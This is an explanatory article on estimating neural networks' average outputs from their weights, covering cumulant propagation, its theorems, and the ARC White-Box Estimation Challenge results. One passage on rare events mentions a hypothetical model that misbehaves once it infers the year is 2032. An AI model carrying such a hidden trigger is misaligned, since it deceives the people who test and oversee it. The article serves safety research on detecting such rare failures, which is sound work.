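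The quadratic also usually takes more computation to evaluate than the network. With ten outputs, it has about 3.1 million coefficients and needs roughly 6.5 million FLOPs per image, about as many as a network with slightly over 4,000 hidden neurons. A linear approximation takes less computation than any network with more than about ten hidden neurons, but it is less accurate than the quadratic. So for predicting single outputs, the quadratic is usually useful because it is easier to analyze than the network, not because it saves computation. Researchers can break it into separate patterns of pixels and see which ones count toward each digit.

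The linear approximation did predict the network's behavior on some unusual inputs. Belrose and Rigg used it to find the ten directions in pixel space that should matter most, then removed them from the test images. Removing four brought the real network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to nearly random guessing, although people could still read the digits. The network's accuracy fell almost exactly as the approximation's did.

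For deeper networks, the method has to work one layer at a time, and the inputs to later layers are not exactly normally distributed. Higher-degree polynomials would be more accurate, but the number of coefficients grows so quickly with degree that Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the practical limit for wide layers.

### A trained second layer

The exact formula for the average no longer works after applying one more nonlinear function to the output. The average then depends on the full distribution of that function's input, because two distributions with the same mean can give different averages after a ReLU. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center worked on networks of this kind, with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights.

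For random MLPs, ARC uses cumulant propagation, which carries means, covariances and some higher-order statistics from layer to layer and drops the rest. ARC doesn't expect this to work when the second layer can have any weights, because the dropped statistics may be the largest.

For example, let a and b be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let c be their product. The means and covariances of a, b and c are all zero, as they would be for three independent coins. But the product abc is always 1, whereas for independent coins it would average 0. An estimator that keeps only means and covariances gives the same estimate in both cases. Random weights would rarely make a network's output depend heavily on such a combination, but training will if that helps the network perform its task.

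ARC solves this by putting the missing information in the explanation. It approximates the function computed before the final nonlinearity by a polynomial and lists the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The list fits if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match, for example more than 10,000 neurons to match 10,000 samples. ARC believes it can also learn the coefficients during training, as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires.

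The estimator must then compute the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of the polynomial's output from the coefficients. Each of these is an infinite sum of products of coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough to approximate the sums. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for a way to skip negligible terms. ARC acknowledged that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. The problem is also still narrow, with only one layer of trained weights and normally distributed inputs.

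### Why training makes prediction harder

Training moves a network's behavior away from an uninformed guess. The 10% guess for the 432-weight network has a squared error of 0.73, while a single random run, scored as 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong, has an expected squared error of only 0.045. Training also makes sampling more accurate, because a network that is nearly always right gets the same score on almost every run. So when estimating the average accuracy of a better-performing network, a mechanistic estimator has more to account for and has to compete with a more accurate sampling estimate.

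Another difficulty is that the details an explanation leaves out may not behave like random noise, as in the most closely studied Max-of-K network. RNNs may be especially difficult because they use the same weights at every step. ARC expects even random RNNs to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, since repeated weights make interesting structure more likely to arise by chance.

A network can become simpler early in training before it becomes more complicated. Belrose and Rigg found that both linear and quadratic approximations became more accurate over the first few hundred steps of training on MNIST. The linear approximation then worsened sharply from somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000 until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's accuracy hardly changed. An estimator that relied on linear structure would have needed a new explanation partway through training.

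The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that a description of how the weights came about can make a trained network look typical again. Winer's essay for ARC uses the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without any training data. A random seed and a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm determine all of its weights. But running that program means repeating all of the training, which would take far more computation than sampling. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these ideas half-baked.

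ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and leaves trained networks for later work.

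## Estimating the average output of random networks without running them

Before training, a network has random weights and no learned structure to explain, so an estimator can work from the weights alone. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that for wide MLPs with random weights, such an estimator can reach a given accuracy with far less computation than sampling. They also measured large savings on networks 256 neurons wide. F in the break-even formula is zero for these networks, so the method can save computation from the first use.

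### The task

The estimator receives the weights of one MLP with n inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and n outputs. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps signals from growing or fading across layers. It then estimates the mean of each output over independent standard normal inputs, with the weights held fixed.

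Most theory about random networks averages over the weights instead of the inputs. That average is zero for every output, because each final weight is as likely to be negative as positive, but zero is a poor estimate of any one network's mean output. Dunbar and Aaronson's correlation formula implies that in a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, the squared mean of an output is typically about twice its variance across inputs. Guessing zero therefore has about twice the squared error of running the network on one random input and using that output as the estimate.

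### Two layers by hand

If a neuron's input z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, Belrose and Rigg's formula for the average output of a ReLU reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

This settles the first hidden layer exactly. The second is harder, because the neurons feeding into it depend on one another.

In a network with a single standard normal input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). If h₁ and h₂ are treated as independent, their difference has a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826, which gives an estimated average output of 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329. But h₁ − h₂ always equals x, so the true average is 0.399 and the estimate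 is 17% too low. The error comes from ignoring the covariance of h₁ and h₂, which is −0.159 because they are never both positive. Including it raises the variance of the difference to exactly 1.

Correct covariances are not always enough to estimate the average correctly. If the next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) instead, its input is |x|, which has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.363. Because |x| is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the neuron's true average output is also 0.798. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would be negative 9% of the time, and ReLU would turn those values into zeros, giving an estimate of 0.824. Correcting this error requires some measure of how the distribution of |x| differs from a normal distribution.

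In a random network of large width n, the correlation between two neurons is much weaker than in these examples, typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. But at that width, each neuron in the next layer combines tens of thousands of pairs. Together, the neglected covariances change its variance by an amount also of order 1/√n, which leads to a mean squared error of order 1/n.

### Cumulants

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part that the covariances already account for. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a normal distribution, so these higher-order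 cumulants measure how a distribution departs from normal. In the earlier example of three coins whose product is always 1, the third-order cumulant is 1.

When activations are multiplied by a weight matrix, each new cumulant is a weighted sum of the old ones, so this step is exact. The multiplication also brings the distribution closer to normal, because each result adds up many activations with random weights. Higher-order cumulants therefore shrink as the network's width n grows. For polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the average square of a covariance between two different neurons is of order 1/n, that of a third-order cumulant is of order 1/n², and that of most fourth-order cumulants is of order 1/n³.

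### Hermite expansions

The activation function is the difficult part, because it bends the distribution. Wu and colleagues handle it with a Hermite expansion, which writes the function φ as a sum of particular polynomials:

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k\,\sigma^k\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's input, and the first four Hermite polynomials, He₀ to He₃, are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. For a smooth function, the coefficient φ̂ₖ is the average of its kth derivative. For ReLU, φ̂₀ is the average output, φ̂₁ is the probability that the neuron is on, and φ̂₂ is the input's probability density at zero. Stopping the sum at some k gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree for normal inputs. Belrose and Rigg's quadratic, 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y², is the expansion of ReLU up to k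 = 2.

A Taylor series would not work here because ReLU has a corner at zero and because, even for a smooth function, infinitely many terms of the series involve only the means and variances, which do not shrink with width. The Hermite coefficients already include the sum of those terms.

If two neurons' inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly normal, the expansion gives the covariance of their outputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_{k,i}\,\hat\phi_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k$$

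In the example above, the inputs are x and −x, with a covariance of −1. The first term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1), or −0.25. Adding the second gives −0.170, and the remaining terms bring the total to the true value of −0.159. The first term alone is a poor approximation here because the neurons are so strongly related. With a correlation of 1/16, the second term is only 2% as large as the first, so the method can drop nearly all the terms in a wide network, where correlations are small.

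### Passing means and covariances through the layers

The version of the method that tracks only means and covariances works as follows.

1. Start with means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0, which describe the inputs exactly.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The list of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each neuron's input as normal, and use exact formulas to find its average output a, its average squared output b and the probability c that it is on.
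4. Set the neuron's new mean to a and its new variance to b − a². For each pair of neurons i and j, multiply their covariance by cᵢcⱼ, which is the first term of the sum above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then multiply the final means by the output weights.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, this takes roughly as much arithmetic as several hundred forward passes.

Step 4 treats variances and covariances differently because a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself. Using only the first term of the sum would give the variance of ReLU's output in the example as 0.25 instead of 0.341, and a wider network would not reduce that error. Computing the variance as b − a² avoids the sum. The same problem affects any higher-order cumulant in which one neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons'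 outputs, such as the covariance between the square of one neuron's output and another neuron's output. They expand φ² or φ³, as well as φ, in Hermite polynomials, then convert the results back to ordinary cumulants.

### Choosing which cumulants to track

Greater accuracy requires tracking more cumulants. To reach a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, the method must track every kind of cumulant whose typical square is larger than that. This includes all orders up to K and, when K is odd, some cumulants of order K + 1. For example, a fourth-order cumulant in which two neurons each appear twice has a typical square of order 1/n², the same as a third-order cumulant, so a method that tracks the third order must track it too. For the same reason, a method that tracks means must also track variances.

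The method needs only the sum of these cumulants over all pairs of neurons, a number Wu and colleagues call the full trace. The next layer's random weights mix the neurons so evenly that this sum determines the cumulants' effect to the required accuracy. With K = 1, for instance, the method tracks the means and the sum of the variances, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

| K | What the method tracks | Mean squared error | Basic time | Factorized time | Sampling time for the same error |
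|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, total variance | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | Means, covariances | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | Third order, one fourth-order total | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | Fourth order | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

Each row of the table also includes the means and covariances from the rows above it. The entries omit constant factors and hold for a fixed number of layers.

The factorized version produces the same estimates with fewer operations. A layer of width 256 has 16.8 million third-order cumulants, and multiplying them all by the weights takes on the order of n⁴ operations, where n is the width. But much of the new third-order dependence at each layer arises when neuron j is correlated with both i and k, and the cumulant for the three is then roughly a product of two covariances and three Hermite coefficients. The factorized method stores the matrices that generate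 these products and multiplies only those matrices by the weights, which takes about n³ operations. Each layer adds more matrices to process at every later layer, so the running time grows with the square of the depth rather than linearly.

Wu and colleagues trace the idea of passing statistics through a network back at least to Frey and Hinton, who published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU's output in 1999. Christiano and colleagues described the general version, which uses cumulants, in 2022. Power cumulants and the full trace are newer, and without them the error stops falling as the network gets wider. ARC says that aiming to beat sampling, a benchmark the 2022 version didn't have, led to their discovery.

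### The theorems and their assumptions

For a network of width n, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic method takes no more than that, and that the factorized method takes only order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, that condition means the estimate must be at least as accurate as one from about 65,000 samples.

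The guarantee for the basic method is weaker than the table suggests because K has to be a whole number. If the target is slightly below 1/n², the method needs K = 3. It then takes time of order n⁴, as much as sampling, though it is more accurate than the target requires. The factorized method keeps at least an n-fold advantage in such cases.

The proof works through the network one layer at a time. It shows first that the true cumulants are as small as the method assumes, and then that the errors from dropping some of them do not grow too much in later layers. It assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended, but they have not been able to control the Hermite series for general functions.

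The researchers do not expect the cumulant series to converge for a network of fixed width, but they do expect any fixed number of its terms to become accurate as the width grows. Adding cumulants can therefore make the estimate worse, as happened in the experiments on narrow networks, whereas a sampling estimate always improves eventually with more samples. The theorems avoid this problem by requiring that ε not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. It is an open question whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on a narrow network as the required accuracy keeps increasing.

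### Results at width 256

The theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't determine how wide a network must be before the method outperforms running the network. Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights. They estimated the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times.

| Hidden layers at width 256 | Factorized methods compared with sampling at equal FLOPs |
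|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across a range of computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. The tanh networks needed random constants added at each layer, because otherwise symmetry would make every average zero.

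The main weakness of these methods is that they do worse on deeper networks. The measurements roughly fit a conjecture that the error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, while the error of sampling does not depend on depth. Under this rule, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16 when K = 4. It also makes the factorized method take four times as much computation, while each sampling run takes only twice as much, so the advantage over sampling falls by a factor of 32. An advantage of 1,000 at two layers would fall to about 30 at four layers and 1 at eight, which is close to the observed results. AIcrowd, which runs an open contest on this task with the Alignment Research Center, notes that the methods break down as depth grows.

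Wu and colleagues also tried a stronger competitor than ordinary random sampling, quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than chance would. It improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so it would remove some of the advantage at four layers but very little at two.

The method compares much less favorably with sampling on running time. It still beat sampling at two hidden layers on NVIDIA B200 chips, but ARC acknowledges that it is often slower overall. Most of the running time went to a small share of the arithmetic, which the researchers had written in unoptimized Python. The FLOP counts also assume software that does not exist yet, which would exploit the symmetry of the cumulants by computing the value for neurons 1, 2 and 3, for example, once instead of six times. For the basic method's multiplication of fourth-order cumulants, the published count is about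 a sixth of the arithmetic the code performs. Wu and colleagues expect better engineering to close most of the gap, particularly for wide networks.

### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of a four-layer network with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They used 205 random networks and grouped the results by how rare the event was.

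The factorized method with K = 3 used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. Sampling with that many runs becomes worse than always answering "zero" once the probability falls below one in 5,695. At probabilities a hundred times smaller, about two in a million, the factorized method's relative error was under 30%. Sampling would need over 6 million runs to do as well, roughly 1,100 times as much computation. The factorized method beat every baseline until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695. At still lower probabilities, no method was much better than answering "zero".

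One baseline used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each threshold's input, then used a normal distribution to calculate the probability of exceeding 3. A second baseline also estimated the third-order cumulant. Both beat plain sampling on the rarest events, and the second came closest to the full method. Much of the full method's advantage therefore comes from assuming that the tail has a predictable shape, and the rest comes from calculating that shape more accurately than sampling can. The comparison did not include importance sampling.

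The assumption about the tail is reasonable for a random network, where each threshold's input is a sum of many weakly related parts. It would not help with Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032. That behavior depends on a specific trigger and may not be predictable from the ordinary range of the model's activations. Wu and Hilton have tested similar extrapolation on small language models.

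### Training a network on the estimate

Ordinary training runs a network on a batch of examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Cumulant propagation estimates the average error as a smooth function of the weights, so a training algorithm can adjust the weights to reduce the estimate without running the network on any examples. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training.

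They tried it by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The researchers treated the two as a single network that receives the same input twice, and propagated means and covariances through it. If A is an output of the teacher and B is the matching output of the student, the loss follows from

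$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The student learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 examples, which used about as much computation per step. One likely reason is that the estimate is reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that a batch of examples gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, and the noise tends to cancel over many steps, whereas the mechanistic estimate has no noise but any bias in it can push the weights in the same wrong direction at every step.

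ARC is interested in the technique more for safety than for efficiency. If a dangerous event is so rare that it never occurs in the training examples, ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. An estimate that includes the event's probability would give the training algorithm a signal to reduce that probability, even if the event had never happened. The distillation experiment did not test this, since its loss contained no rare event.

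### Random half-spaces and random products

Before working on MLPs, ARC solved the simpler problem of estimating what fraction of all directions lie inside every one of k random half-spaces. A half-space here is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. This fraction is also the probability that k neurons in a one-layer random network are all on at once.

Under the presumption of independence, the fraction of space inside all k half-spaces is 1/2ᵏ. For two half-spaces, this is right if they face perpendicular directions, but if the angle between those directions is 80 degrees, the true fraction is 27.8% instead of 25%. With many half-spaces, such corrections interact. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) describes ARC's estimator, which adds the half-spaces one at a time. It starts with a function equal to 1 everywhere, multiplies it by a function that is 1 inside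 the next half-space and 0 outside, and then replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. After the last half-space, it computes the exact average of the final polynomial. The researchers had difficulty making this fast enough to compete with sampling until they wrote the polynomials in Hermite form.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other averages of a product of random factors. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step so that it never becomes too large to handle. ARC knows the distribution of the remaining factors, so it can calculate which features of the running product are likely to affect the final average most, and it keeps only those. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern, with network layers in place of factors.

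Counting the solutions of a random 3-SAT formula is one such problem, because an assignment is a solution only if it satisfies every clause. ARC reports that its estimators roughly match or beat sampling on half-spaces and random 3-SAT, apart from logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the worst-case hardness of 3-SAT, because the formulas are random. ARC's estimator was still well behind sampling on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. The permanent of such a matrix counts the ways to choose one entry from each row and column so that every chosen entry is a 1.

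### Trained weights and real inputs

Training can make some of the dropped cumulants important, so ARC hopes to identify those cumulants in an explanation and update it after every training step. The explanation might be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, but ARC doesn't think this idea works as stated. For example, a network could first scramble its own weights with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and the important structure would then be in the scrambled result.

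The methods also require a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for board games and simulations but not for the questions people ask a chatbot. Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests learning the input distribution from samples and using mechanistic analysis only for the network. This relaxes ARC's strictness about samples somewhat, but Winer argues that it is safe to trust samples of the outside world because nothing has optimized the world to fool the people testing a model.

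Winer's simplest example is a single input with a normal distribution of known variance but unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output for that distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the "network" outputs 1 if the input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The input exceeds 3 about once in 740 samples. With many samples, calculating this probability from the estimated mean gives a squared error about 70 times smaller than counting how often the samples exceed 3. This gain depends on the inputs being normally distributed. If large values were more common than in a normal distribution, the calculated probability would be too low, however many samples were used to estimate the mean.

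## An open contest between analysis and sampling

When a network is 256 neurons wide, cumulant propagation loses its advantage over sampling at about eight hidden layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was confident that others could improve on this, and in May 2026 it opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd. ARC wrote at the start that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The contest also tested this view, because AIcrowd allowed any method, including plain sampling.

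### Rules and scoring

Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates every neuron's average activation over standard normal inputs. AIcrowd compares the estimates with averages from a billion runs of the same network, and ranks entries only on the final layer. A software library counts the program's FLOPs, and if the program exceeds the FLOP limit on a network, AIcrowd replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

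The contest had three rounds. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced networks four times as wide and half as deep as those in Phase 1.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | FLOP budget per network |
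|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

In every round the budget pays for about 65,000 forward passes. The score also rewards entries that use less than the full budget. If C is the computation used and B is the budget,

$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max(0.1,\ C/B)$$

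and lower scores are better. The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so using less than a tenth of the budget earns no further discount.

Once random sampling reaches that floor, adding runs leaves the score unchanged, because doubling the runs halves the error and doubles the multiplier. Below the floor, extra runs reduce the error without raising the multiplier. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a first submission that sampled 5,000 runs and used 8% of the budget. Doubling the runs improved the score from 3.85 × 10^−7 to 2.88 × 10^−7, and the entrant expected no gain from doubling them again.

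### Evenly spread inputs

ARC had the impression that the best warm-up entries combined variants of its own third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks. AIcrowd reported that the best methods with 32 layers instead tended to be variations on sampling.

Most of those methods remain unpublished. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the write-ups on the contest's forum, cites an entrant who checked 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that had beaten the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The best of the documented entries ran the network on inputs chosen to be evenly spread.

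The idea depends on these networks having no constant terms, so that doubling an input doubles every activation. An estimator can therefore average over the input's length with an exact formula and sample only its direction. Random directions crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, so the entrants used a fixed set of directions known to mathematicians for its evenness. The set has 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions. Lines along any two directions from different groups cross at the same angle, about 86 degrees. Adding the opposite of every direction gives 66,048 inputs, roughly as many as the budget allows.

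Pairing each input with its opposite helps because their errors partly cancel. Whenever an input turns on a first-layer neuron, the opposite input turns it off. If the neuron's input has variance 1, the average of the two outputs has a variance of 0.091, compared with 0.170 for two unrelated inputs. The benefit shrinks in deeper layers. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, pairing reduced the final-layer error by a factor of 1.33.

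Team Puffi's *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* compares several ways of choosing inputs on 50 networks, with the same number of forward passes for each. Random inputs gave 2.36 times the mean squared error of 128 of the groups, and a standard quasi-Monte Carlo sequence with opposite pairs gave 1.39 times. In an update to the census, jamesrahenry (2026) describes another entrant's proof that, judged by the formula for infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the full 129 groups by more than 0.024%.

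Further gains therefore have to come from the particular network, and the samplers did use its weights. Team Puffi first ran 1,536 inputs to find neurons that almost never turn on, then left those neurons out of the remaining runs. It also used an analytic estimate of the averages at the ninth layer, where such estimates are still very accurate, so the difference between this estimate and the sampled average is mostly sampling error. The program used a regression on the sampled activations to predict how much of that error reaches the last layer, then subtracted three quarters of the prediction. On 50 networks this lowered the final error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 26%.

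Team Puffi's approach, the best documented, scored 9.1 × 10^−8, about seven times better than the contest's random-sampling reference of 6.47 × 10^−7. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) gives that reference and reports 1.55 × 10^−7 for an earlier entry based on the same directions. pranay212's *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651* reports a lower error than Team Puffi's, 1.55 × 10^−7 against 1.89 × 10^−7, but that entry used more computation and scored worse, at 1.23 × 10^−7.

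Two entries scored much better than any of these, and no published technique could account for their low errors. According to jamesrahenry, they disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored the round.

### Why analysis lost at 32 layers

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) is the clearest account of an analytic entry, which Keenan Pepper of AE Studio developed with Anthropic's Claude models. Pepper answers "no, not yet" to the contest's question of whether one can predict a network's average activations more accurately from its weights than by running it many times. The entry never runs the network, and its mean squared error was 1.5 × 10^−5, compared with about 3.8 × 10^−6 for quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of FLOPs. Activations in these networks are typically around 1 in size, so the typical errors were about 0.004 and 0.002.

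The main obstacle was the third-order cumulants. Pepper calculated that carrying all of them through 32 layers would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget. The entry instead uses 1.5% of the budget to track a 256 × 256 slice, which describes how the square of one neuron's input varies with another neuron's input. In the deeper layers, the tracked slice accounts for only about half of the variation in the true slice, while the full calculation would account for 93%.

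Pepper then measured how much better the method would do with perfect information. Supplying the true slice at every layer reduced the error to 7.0 × 10^−6, still worse than quasi-Monte Carlo. Supplying the true means and covariances reduced it to 8.1 × 10^−7, 4.7 times better than quasi-Monte Carlo. No real entry could do this, because finding the true values takes far more runs than the budget allows. Even so, the best possible score with that error is 8.1 × 10^−8, only 11% better than Team Puffi's score. Pepper concludes that the rest of this research program could improve contest scores by at most a factor of two, and that the obstacles prevent even that.

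The experiments also showed that the most elaborate part of the entry, a learned attention module that corrected the covariances, had almost no effect. The module accounted for 61% of the computation counted against the entry, but switching it off changed the error by 0.02%. Removing it would have improved the score by 23%, but Pepper discovered this only after the round had closed.

Making one step of an analytic method more exact can also make the result worse. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* began as an attempt to improve covariance propagation. The entrant tried three replacements for its rough formula for the covariances after a ReLU. None improved the estimate, and the theoretically exact one was the worst, because the rough formula's error had partly cancelled the error from treating activations as normally distributed. The entrant had believed for some time that the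 analytic method was more accurate than sampling, because they had misread a table in the contest's software. Under the official scoring, the analytic method's error was 8.4 × 10^−5, compared with 1.2 × 10^−5 for 5,000 random runs.

That comparison understates how well covariance propagation does, because the scoring rule has a floor. The method needs only about 0.8% of the budget at this size, equivalent to roughly 500 forward passes. Pepper's version had an error of 5.9 × 10^−5, compared with about 8 × 10^−5 expected from 500 random runs. With equal computation, the simplest analytic method is therefore about level with random sampling even at 32 layers. It loses the contest because there is no reward for stopping at 0.8%, and a sampler can use the remaining computation to run thousands more inputs. The more elaborate analytic entries were attempts to make good use of that computation.

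The most interesting attempt was Team Puffi's other entry, which follows third-order cumulant propagation but adds a compressed version of the fourth-order statistics. It rebuilds this version at each layer from at most four patterns in how the covariances respond to change. jamesrahenry reports that on 30 test networks, this cut the error by 77% compared with the third-order method. It also beat the full fourth-order method, which keeps all of those statistics, by 48%. The entry used about half the budget, while the full method would need around a hundred times the budget. Its error was still 7.9 times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The entry scored 1.65 × 10^−6, about two and a half times worse than plain random sampling.

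*Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a less accurate method that scored better (9.97 × 10^−7) because it used only 17% of the budget, but it still scored worse than random sampling.

The estimates get worse with depth because each layer adds approximation errors that later layers pass on. In Team Puffi's tests, the error grew as the number of layers to the power 2.7 for the third-order method, 4.1 for the fourth-order method and 2.2 for the team's own method. The (L/n)ᴷ conjecture, which Wu and colleagues fitted to shallower networks, predicts powers of 3 and 4 for the two standard methods, so it seems reasonably accurate at 32 layers.

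### Wider and shallower networks

AIcrowd chose the final round's networks "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, and the ranking of the methods reversed. The table gives scores in units of 10^−7, and lower scores are better.

| Method | 256 wide, 32 layers | 1,024 wide, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.5 | about 12 |
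| Covariance propagation | 66 | 3.9 |
| Higher-order cumulant propagation | 10 | 0.054 |

Even the covariance program that ARC supplied as an example now beat random sampling by a factor of three. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an early write-up, gained a further 25% by averaging the two methods' estimates, with three quarters of the weight on covariance propagation. That gain soon became irrelevant as entrants made third-order methods fit the budget.

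The best account of how they did so is *Everything we tried*, a September post by 504aldo, an entrant then ranked about tenth. 504aldo explains that Wu and colleagues' third-order algorithm would take 3.7 times the budget at this size. Each ReLU layer introduces departures from normality, and most of the computation goes into carrying each of them through all the later layers. 504aldo found that the next ReLU layer uses only a small part of this information, and rearranged the calculation to produce that part directly. Departures also become simpler as they pass through the network, so fewer numbers can describe those introduced many layers earlier. These and other changes brought the algorithm down to 37% of the budget, and faster matrix multiplication and other programming improvements then brought it down to 25%. That last reduction doesn't depend on understanding the network, and a sampler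 could benefit from the same multiplication methods.

The third-order method alone had an error of 4.5 × 10^−8. Team Puffi's results imply that the same method's error on the deeper, narrower networks is about 1.2 × 10^−5, roughly 270 times higher. The (L/n)ᴷ conjecture predicts a factor of 512, although the two implementations may differ in detail.

504aldo halved the error again, to about 2.1 × 10^−8, mostly by approximating the fourth-order statistics. Calculating them in full would have used nearly the whole budget. In 504aldo's version of the method, most of them were close to a fixed multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier for each layer. Nobody has explained why. Another entrant tested this rule on a different fourth-order statistic and found it almost exact in the first layer but useless by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the rule applies only to the quantity used in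 the program, where the fit improves with depth, and corrected the description.

Matching 504aldo's error with random inputs would take about 3.7 million runs. The program uses as much arithmetic as about 17,000 runs, so it beats random sampling by a factor of about 220. Structured sampling would be a fair comparison, but 504aldo gives no separate score for it. If evenly spread inputs and the accompanying savings improved sampling by a factor of seven here too, analysis would still lead by a factor of about 30. The improvement may be smaller, because the full set of even directions grows with the number of inputs to the network. With 1,024 inputs, the set contains more than a million directions, about 16 times as many as the budget allows.

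Adding sampling to the analytic estimate also stopped helping. 504aldo calculated that a combined method would need to reduce the variance of its samples by a factor of at least 33 to be worth the computation, and the best available technique reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

It is less clear how the leading entries worked. On 10 September the top program had an error of 1.7 × 10^−8 and used 16% of the budget, better than 504aldo's program on both counts. Its error was also lower than 504aldo's method can reach even with exact arithmetic. 504aldo does not know how the leaders did it, but guesses that they represented the statistics differently. Sampling alone is an unlikely explanation, because 16% of the budget allows about 10,000 runs, and reaching this error by random sampling would take over 4 million. Cumulant propagation was competitive, but it is not known whether the winners used it.

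These rankings are also provisional. The contest accepted entries for five more weeks, and the prizes depend on a private rerun with new networks. The rerun penalizes programs tuned to the public networks. AIcrowd was due to name the winners on 15 November.

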